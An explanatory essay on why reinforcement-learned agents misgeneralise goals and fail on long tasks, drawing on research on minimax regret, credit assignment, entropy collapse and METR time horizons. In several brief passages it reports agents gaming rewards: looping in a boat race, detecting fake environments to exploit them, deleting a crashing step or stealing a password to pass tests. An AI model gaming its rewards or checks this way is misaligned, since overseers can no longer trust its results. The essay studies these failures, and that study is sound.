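The direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. An agent in a maze experiment needed more variation. The cheese always appeared somewhere near one corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

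These experimenters knew which coincidence to break, but developers often won't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that automatically looks for levels that break such coincidences. The paper's main example is a mouse that earns 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner.

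Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 0.5 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then scores at most 0.005 less on average than a perfect mouse. Training rarely finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can always produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish it from the intended goal is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the best score.

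Their remedy is to minimise the agent's largest possible regret. If V(π; Λ) is the expected reward of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ, the aim is to find the policy π that minimises

max over Λ of [ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ) ]

The expression in brackets is the regret. In practice, a program called the *adversary* looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will pick mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse loses nearly a whole point, however rare such mazes were originally. A perfect policy has no regret in any maze, so a policy within 0.01 of the best possible result has an average regret of at most 0.01, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

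An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret would not work as well. It could choose mazes in which the cheese is walled off, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret in such a maze is zero because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with domain randomisation, which trains the agent on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In the corner maze and in a version of the keys-and-chests game, randomisation failed until about 10 per cent of levels were revealing. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some succeeded with fewer. The most advanced method could also edit levels and had access to the exact best score for each. It performed well in all three games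 even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

Without the exact best scores, the adversary had to estimate regret from the highest score an agent had ever reached on a level. This worked badly in the keys-and-chests game, where an agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a revealing level. In that game, the advanced method did worse than plain randomisation. The adversary also failed if no revealing levels existed at the start and its edits could not create any.

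The guarantee therefore covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and only if the reward is correct in them. This can include rare situations, but not ones that nobody thought to make possible. For example, an adversary that can switch off the package server can't produce a level in which a security team matters if the simulated company doesn't have one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method only in grid games. For a language-model agent, regret on a task known to be solvable could simply be 1 minus the agent's success rate. It would be harder to generate realistic tasks in which the substitute goal fails, and to score them correctly.

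### Whether broad pretraining removes these problems

The agents in these games were trained only on the games, whereas a language model has been trained on text about coins, keys and servers, and about people trying one thing after another. It can keep a record of its failed attempts in its context, as the elimination strategy requires. A user can also tell it the goal in words, so it doesn't have to infer from rewards whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. These are good reasons to expect pretraining to help with both problems.

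*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in nine small grid games drawn in text characters. The prompts didn't describe the objectives or the rewards, but all four models came close to the maximum score in two of the games. In another, which tests whether an agent copes when the layout changes, the best possible score was about 40 and the models scored between −7 and −55. GPT-5-mini apparently had the right aim and sometimes found its way around the lava, but at other times it misjudged which column it was in and moved up into the lava.

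Most of the other failures in the study involved badly chosen rewards, so they are weaker evidence about goal misgeneralisation. In a boat race, an agent could earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling one version of the Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its score on the intended task from −9 to 22. Another version, which reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without that instruction. Stating the goal clearly helps but may not be enough. In a game about accepting interruption, the same reasoning model got the highest score because it mistook the tile marked "I" for an item to collect. Someone who saw only the score would have wrongly concluded that the model respected interruption.

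Training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning brings back part of the problem of acting in new environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a search engine and a simulated household. Performance in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, while average performance in the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points. After training in a grid world, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 29 to 10.

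The benefits of training transferred much better within one environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. This fits the distinction between new variants and new kinds of obstacle, because the other environments had different actions and observations and required different background knowledge. Training on several environments, in turn or mixed together, gave better overall results. Both models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may transfer more of what they learn.

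Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but the models learned to choose the position, which also affected their answers on unrelated data. Further training with the correct answers in varied positions reversed the effect, though unevenly. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that saw harmful requests written in one style and harmless requests in another, and learned to respond to the style instead of the harm.

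In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They first taught a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but fell from 40 per cent to zero when the same questions were labelled B. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had selected the character that refuses them. This shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely in models without this preparation.

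In the mathematical model behind the experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues consider a fixed set of policies and let training change only how probable each one is. If two policies earn the same top reward, the one that started out more probable gains probability faster, so its lead keeps growing. This suggests that when reward doesn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level, the agent tends to learn whichever goal pretraining made more likely. That helps when the intended goal is also the one that most human writing would suggest.

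Pretraining helps less when the instruction is incomplete. "Repair the program" specifies the result the engineer wants, and pretraining gives the software agent a good deal of information about what engineers usually mean. Neither is enough for the agent to determine whether she would want it to work around this outage. If working around outages always earned reward in training, reinforcement learning will have made that response more probable.

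## Learning when success is rare and comes late

Even when the reward is correct and training includes the obstacle, an agent may fail to learn how to get past it. Successes may be too rare, or it may be unclear which of the agent's many actions produced them. Once the agent has found one route that works, further training tends to make it abandon the others.

### Too few successes

Suppose the software agent succeeds at a hard repair once in a thousand attempts. A group of 16 attempts then contains at least one success with a probability of only

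1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 0.016

In the other 98.4 per cent of groups, every attempt fails, so the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most with problems beyond a model's current abilities, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

Recoveries from unusual obstacles are rarer still. If a server outage occurs in one episode in 1,000 and the agent recovers from one outage in 100, a rewarded recovery appears once in 100,000 episodes. Even then, the reward may have no effect. Suppose the outage affects one attempt in a group of 16 and the other 15 succeed. If the agent recovers, all 16 attempts score 1 and the recovery gets an advantage of zero. If it doesn't, the failed attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, so training discourages everything the agent tried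 during the outage, including any sensible first steps.

The designers can avoid this by making the outage happen in all 16 attempts. About 15 per cent of such groups would contain a recovery, and a recovery that was the only one in its group would get an advantage of +3.87. But the designers can only do this for an outage they have thought of.

Running more attempts helps only if the agent has some chance of success. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives this as the reason AI companies need so many recordings of human experts even though GRPO already generates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

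Cai and colleagues try to use far fewer examples. They let a model attempt each maths problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They then train the model on a teacher model's solutions to just 20 problems, ten that the student solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. Next, they apply reinforcement learning on a mixture that leaves out easy problems where possible but keeps enough solvable ones for the groups to contain successes. They run this cycle three times. For the software agent, the equivalent would be a few recordings of an engineer dealing with an outage, followed by practice on outages of suitable difficulty.

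### One score for hundreds of actions

When an attempt does succeed, training has to determine which actions deserve the credit, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in a long attempt by a language model, the actions that mattered may be among more than 100,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage and relies on comparisons between attempts to cancel out the resulting errors.

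Those comparisons are noisy. Suppose the software agent succeeds in 55 per cent of attempts in which it reads the administrators' notices early on, and in 50 per cent of the others. In a group of 16, half of which include reading the notices, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of about

√(0.5 / 8) = 0.25

The standard deviation is five times the real difference of 0.05. In about a third of such groups, the attempts in which the agent doesn't read the notices do better by luck, and the update makes the agent less likely to read them. To bring the standard deviation down to half the real difference, the agent would need about 800 attempts of each kind. The same updates also make hundreds of other actions more or less likely, mostly by chance.

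A pass-or-fail score also contains little information. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that each token in pretraining can provide up to about 16 bits. A pass or fail provides at most one bit about an entire attempt, and an average of only 0.011 bits if the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks the comparison of bits is misleading. In a conversation reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), he said that a model trained to imitate must match every token of the example, so the few that matter are lost among the rest. Reinforcement learning transmits only whether the answer was right, which is the part that matters. This explains why so little information can be so useful, but the score still doesn't identify which action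 to repeat.

One remedy is to reward individual steps. The designers might give the software agent 0.2 points for finding out why the installation failed and 0.3 for getting the right library, so that it learns something even from failed attempts. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as progress, or train another model to judge it, and the agent may learn to collect the points without finishing the repair. Useful detours can also look like setbacks. If the agent deletes a half-installed library to start cleanly, a scoring system that rewards steady progress will penalise it.

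Another remedy is to train a second network to estimate the chance of success, V(s), from each state s, as PPO does. When reward comes only at the end, the advantage of an action is then roughly the change in this estimate:

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If finding a copy of the library on the disk raises the agent's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, that action gets +0.5. If another retry lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.28, the retry gets −0.02. When the final score is used as the last estimate, these changes add up to the final score minus the first estimate, so one score is shared among all the actions.

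The second network is often as large as the agent's own, which makes training more expensive. Its estimates are also least reliable in states it has rarely seen, such as those that follow an unusual obstacle. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, the speaker recommends starting from a model that can already judge whether outcomes are correct. The speaker's team reported strong but unpublished results in mathematics with this method. They did not see the reflection and backtracking that later appeared in DeepSeek-R1, so better credit assignment alone evidently didn't make their model reconsider a failing approach. The speaker attributes the difference to R1's better base model, longer context and greater computing power.

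The designers can also measure the chance of success directly by *branching*. They save the state of the machine partway through an attempt, let the agent continue from there 16 times, and count the successes. This needs no second network, but the estimate has a standard error of up to 0.125. Branching after each of 200 actions would require 3,200 continuations, about as much work as 1,600 full attempts, so branching is practical only at a few selected points.

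Branching also helps the agent learn to recover. If the designers save the state just after an outage begins and let the agent practise from there, and it recovers from 1 per cent of outages, it will recover once per 100 attempts instead of once per 100,000. Cai and colleagues mention a similar method for reasoning problems, in which the model starts from later parts of a solution so that it faces an easier version of the problem first.

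AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible continuations before every move. The search found a better move than its neural network did alone, and the network learned to copy that move, so training didn't have to work out which moves had led to a win. Searching this way is easy in Go because a program can restore any position exactly. A software agent in an isolated copy of a machine can do almost the same, but nobody can undo the effect of a message that a colleague has already read.

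### Losing the alternatives

Reinforcement learning also narrows what an agent tries. Researchers measure the variety of a policy's choices by its *entropy*,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible action. Suppose that after a timeout the software agent searches the disk with probability 0.5, rewrites the program with probability 0.3, and asks the engineer with probability 0.2. The entropy is 1.03. If searching the disk nearly always works in training, the probabilities may become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.11.

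The agent now handles familiar outages better, but learning to do so has made it harder to learn to handle an outage that only the engineer can resolve. If it trains on such an outage next, only 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will include one that asks her, compared with 97 per cent before.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between a model's entropy H and its test score R:

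R = −a eᴴ + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of −a + b when entropy reaches zero. According to a 2025 summary with the same title, the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73 per cent of the entropy and produced 76 per cent of the eventual improvement. The formula fits these figures well. If entropy starts at 0.4, for instance, losing 73 per cent of it should produce 77 per cent of the possible gain.

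Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Strengthening an already likely action lowers entropy, while strengthening a rare one usually raises it. Throughout their training runs, likely actions tended to have high advantages, so entropy kept falling.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that once an agent does better than random choice, its maximum possible entropy falls as its expected reward rises. Suppose there are 100 possible responses to an outage, and 4 of them work. An agent that picks at random has an entropy of 4.6 and succeeds 4 per cent of the time, whereas one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can have an entropy of at most 2.0. A perfect agent could still use all four working responses equally often, with an entropy of 1.4. So the theorem explains why the agent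 drops responses that fail, but not why it drops ones that work. A likelier reason for that is that the working response that starts out most common appears in more groups, so training strengthens it more often, and the others lose probability to it.

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates to the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 45.8 with plain GRPO to 52.2. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points. *Recipe* reports improvement on every benchmark, but in its table Clip-Cov scores slightly lower than GRPO on one of them with both models. The scores don't show whether the models kept a wider range of working solutions.

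It is also unsettled whether entropy itself limits performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings and asks whether there is any direct causal link. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a trained model's output more random until its entropy matched that of the base model. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts than it had before, but still fewer than the base model, so choosing more randomly apparently isn't enough for a model to recover lost solutions.

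### What many attempts reveal

Yue and colleagues' comparison is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or sharpens those they already have. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while its trained version always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 50 per cent at both pass@1 and pass@256, while the base model rises from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

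Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of GRPO doesn't explain the pattern.

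With so many attempts, a model might get some maths answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to 25 school maths problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass all the tests, which is further evidence against guessing. Their evidence that all the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models is weaker. It includes a test of how likely a base model was to produce the trained model's answers, but that test used only two problems.

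Cai and colleagues cite contrary results, in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve. In their own experiments with five models, standard reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, which supports Yue and colleagues. Their curriculum raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. So the range can grow, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher's 20 solutions per round. Yue and colleagues had found that copying a stronger model widens the range.

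The best evidence that reward alone can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before is still Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with string puzzles. Zhai and colleagues studied a model with a search tool, which is closer to an agent's work, and found that reinforcement learning only slightly raised the number of questions the model could solve within 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns may give a model experience it can't get from single answers to maths problems, but they didn't test this.

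Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. According to 张, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. At 0.5 per cent, at least one of 256 attempts would succeed 72 per cent of the time, so pass@256 would usually count the task as solvable before training. Whether the ability is new or was merely unreliable before makes little difference to an engineer who needs her program repaired. The distinction matters more for obstacles that the agent has never overcome, because training by reward alone then has no successes to reinforce.

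### Tasks that cannot be repeated

All the remedies so far take a lot of practice. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this limits which skills AI companies can train. He says a task has to be checkable and also "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt identical copies of it.

Patel's reason is that models learn far less from each example than people do, by his estimate about a million times less. After years of building a business, nobody can go back and change one decision to see how much it mattered. This is the credit assignment problem again, but without repeated attempts to average out the noise. Patel thinks models will need to learn from small amounts of real experience, including what happens when people use them at work.

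Patel expects AI companies to answer that inefficient training may not matter if their bet pays off and models can learn new skills within a session. O'Neill gives a similar reply in a post collected by Backlist, where he accepts the million-fold gap but says it is "measuring the wrong loop". Patel doubts that learning within a session will extend far enough. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

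In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked O'Neill, Millidge and John Schulman, the chief scientist at Thinking Machines, which technical problem would most likely be to blame if superintelligent AI hadn't transformed the world by 2036. Millidge named a lasting gap between training environments and reality, but thought it unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. Schulman said the areas where models' judgement is weakest might keep holding them back. He also observed, as 张 reports, that training on checkable tasks has improved models at tasks that are harder to check, although nobody had reason to expect this beforehand.

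These are the impressions of people who train models, and they may reflect unpublished results. The published evidence is less encouraging. When Xi and colleagues trained small language models in one environment, the models improved little in others. Larger models trained in thousands of environments may do much better, but Schulman himself said it is hard to predict when models will generalise.

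Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* makes a case closer to Patel's. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. Simulation works less well for hammering a nail, because if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. The article compares programming to walking, because a programming language behaves the same in training as in use. Most office work, it argues, is more like hammering because it involves other people.

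Patel acknowledges that companies can build copies of websites and office software for agents to practise on. This takes a lot of work now, but he expects it to take much less once AI can write accurate copies. The copies also have to be convincing. Federico Cassano, who leads research on the coding model Composer 2 at the software company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get more reward. An agent that does this may learn ways around obstacles that work only in the copy.

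Copied software also leaves out the people who use it. Designers can easily switch off a simulated package server, but it is much harder to simulate a security team that notices the agent's workaround and decides how to respond.

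## Holding one course over a long task

Suppose a repair involves ten obstacles and the software agent overcomes each one 80 per cent of the time. If the obstacles are independent and a single failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes with a probability of only

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

If it could repair half of its failures, it would get past each obstacle 90 per cent of the time, and its chance of finishing would rise to 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

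Small gains in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is why progress can look slow on short tests even as models become able to finish much longer tasks.

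The calculation leaves out why the agent fails. The agent may consistently pursue the wrong result, or start pursuing the right one and then stray from it. Real mistakes are also rarely independent, because one mistake can make the next more likely.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two agents could often fail to repair the crashing program in different ways. One might delete the crashing step every time. The other might sometimes make the repair, sometimes install the wrong library, and sometimes break a configuration file and stop. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* which kind of failure will become more common as models improve and their tasks get harder. The title comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

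The paper splits a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

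Suppose the agent's repair passes a software test in a share p of attempts. If we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to a total error of 1 − p. An agent that passes 3 times in 10 has an error of 0.7, with 0.49 from bias² and 0.21 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real software bugs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. In one example, which they picked for its high variance, they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

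Questions that take longer reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model inconsistent, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

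Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. All these models are now well out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current agents fail, and the trends may have changed too. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

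### Whether it takes special effort to train an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an *optimiser*, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a valley in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 paths generated by a hand-written program. Each network then had to take 2,048 steps of its own from thousands of starting points.

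As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Their end points became centred more accurately on the lowest point, but the scatter shrank more slowly. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps coherently.

Two features of the experiment limit how far we can generalise from this result. The networks learned by imitation alone, so their errors may have compounded more than those of an agent trained by reinforcement learning would. Every step in the demonstrations also had the same length, so even a perfect copy would keep overshooting the lowest point and end up scattered around it. Some of the remaining variance may therefore come from the demonstrator.

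Hägele and colleagues also make a more general argument. A language model that generates actions is a *dynamical system*, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule. Systems that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. The researchers infer that AI systems won't act as optimisers "without considerable effort", and that training them to do so will be no easier than training other properties.

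But training doesn't pick systems at random. Programs that add numbers correctly are also a tiny share of all possible programs, yet we still expect a machine built to add to do so correctly. The argument is also about exact optimisers. Agents that usually get back on course after a setback are less rare, and they are good enough for most purposes.

The paper's second argument is stronger. Variance accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds a random deviation with a variance of 1. After 1,000 uncorrected steps the total variance is 1,000. Now suppose the agent removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation before each step. The variance v then settles where

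v = 0.9²v + 1

which gives v = 5.3, however long the task lasts. Even weak correction keeps the agent near its course, provided that it can detect the deviation and undo it. If the software agent installs the wrong version of a library, the tests may reveal the mistake and the agent can install another. If it deletes the only copy of a database, there is nothing left to correct.

Training agents to pursue goals takes effort, but AI companies already make that effort when they reward agents for finishing long tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such training strengthens recovery, at least in small models. The argument from dynamical systems gives a reason to think goal pursuit won't appear by accident, but much less reason to think it will stay weak in agents that companies train for it.

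### What error-incoherence leaves out

On LessWrong, RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the share of a model's error that comes from variance indicates little about the error's size. He imagined a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, but it hardly ever errs, so nobody should expect it to be bad at pursuing its goals. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. Sohl-Dickstein replied that we would be in a much better position if we had a model with so little bias. He also trusts measured relationships between kinds of error more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems.

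RobertM is right about the measure. By the formula for a single test, an agent that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and one that passes once in ten has 0.1, even though the first agent is far better at holding its course. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence". The current version calls it "error-incoherence", which is less likely to mislead.

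Bias and variance also don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and lost ones. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias although no unwanted goal is involved. If the software agent steals a password in half of its attempts, its results vary, but it may pursue the repair with great determination in each of those attempts. Error-incoherence is based on comparing separate attempts, so it doesn't measure what the agent does within one.

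Hägele and colleagues limit the conclusion to tasks with a well-specified objective. If the objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to make up most of the error in very capable models. An agent that learns to delete the crashing step because the test rewards doing so would be an example.

Later measurements suggest that consistent failure is common on long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its test tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task is scored only as passed or failed, variance accounts for at most about 17 per cent of GPT-5's error on these tasks. GPT-5 may have kept failing some tasks because it lacked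 a skill they required, not necessarily because it was pursuing something else. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides some inconsistency, because an agent that fails in a different way each time gets the same score as one that repeats the same mistake.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they carry it out badly. They gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models still failed when a simple task became long enough.

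The length of the text was only part of the reason. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the text they were continuing contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns in pretraining to continue a text the way it began, so after a record full of errors, another error may be the natural continuation.

Self-conditioning makes repair less valuable than it appears from the opening arithmetic. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of them and repairs half of its mistakes. Unrepaired mistakes then end 0.5 per cent of attempts at each step, so the agent finishes with a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61. If the first mistake raises the error rate to 4 per cent for the rest of the task, the chance of finishing falls to 0.48, even though the agent still repairs half of its mistakes.

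One remedy is to start a fresh session with a short summary of the work so far, which removes the earlier mistakes from the agent's context. The summary should still record which approaches failed, without the pages of faulty work that led up to each failure. If it leaves out that the agent has already tried the copy of the library on the disk, the agent may well try it again.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were less affected and could also execute much longer tasks in one go. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning is associated with errors that are less consistent, because Sinha and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model. Reasoning may help a model notice its mistakes even if unusually long reasoning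 is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that every further minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. Minutes are measured by how long a skilled person would need, since an agent may work much faster. One reason to expect a constant hazard rate is that a longer task contains more steps, any of which can end the attempt.

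A constant hazard gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length h, its chance of completing one of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

METR calls h the agent's *50% time horizon*. To estimate it, METR measures how long skilled people take on each task, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. On Ord's model, it should be log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times h, and the 99% horizon would be a seventieth of h.

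On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, which the model predicts to be 44 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the length of task that the agent could complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

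The short 80% horizons mean that success rates fall quickly with task length among fairly short tasks and more slowly among longer ones. Ord concluded in 2026 that hazard rates probably decline during a task, meaning that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further in, but differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

Suppose half of all tasks have a 50 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half have a 5 per cent risk. The agent then completes 72.5 per cent of one-hour tasks, 57.6 per cent of two-hour tasks and 49.1 per cent of three-hour tasks. Its success rate falls by a relative 20.5 per cent from one hour to two, but only 14.8 per cent from two to three. The hourly risk therefore appears to fall, although it stays constant within each task, because the agent fails most of the risky tasks in the first two hours and its remaining successes increasingly come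 from the safe ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that tasks with different constant hazards can always explain a curve of METR's type when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 meet that condition. Their figures rule out a single half-life for all tasks, but the hazard within each task could still be constant, or even rise as the task goes on.

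Tasks also differed widely in how reliably GPT-5 completed them. It succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of tasks and failed all six on about another third. If every attempt had had an independent one-half chance of success, each of these outcomes would have occurred on only about one task in 64.

Zhao shows that repeated attempts can help distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant, two successful attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as one successful attempt at a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If both one-hour attempts succeed more often than the single two-hour attempt, the hazard probably rises as a task goes on. This holds even when some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix of risks is the same at every task length.

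By this test, the hazard seems to rise. Zhao cites a calculation that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In his own analysis of METR's original tasks, the results for five leading models also suggest a rising hazard. On METR's newer tasks, whether the hazard appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times.

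We would expect a rising hazard if agents gradually drift off course or accumulate mistakes they don't repair. But Zhao points out that the same result could appear if human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for an agent. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

### The latest horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more to string actions together than to carry out a single one. The paper behind it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa and colleagues, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Much of the progress therefore seems to have come from the kind of repair that raises the chance of passing ten obstacles from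 11 to 35 per cent.

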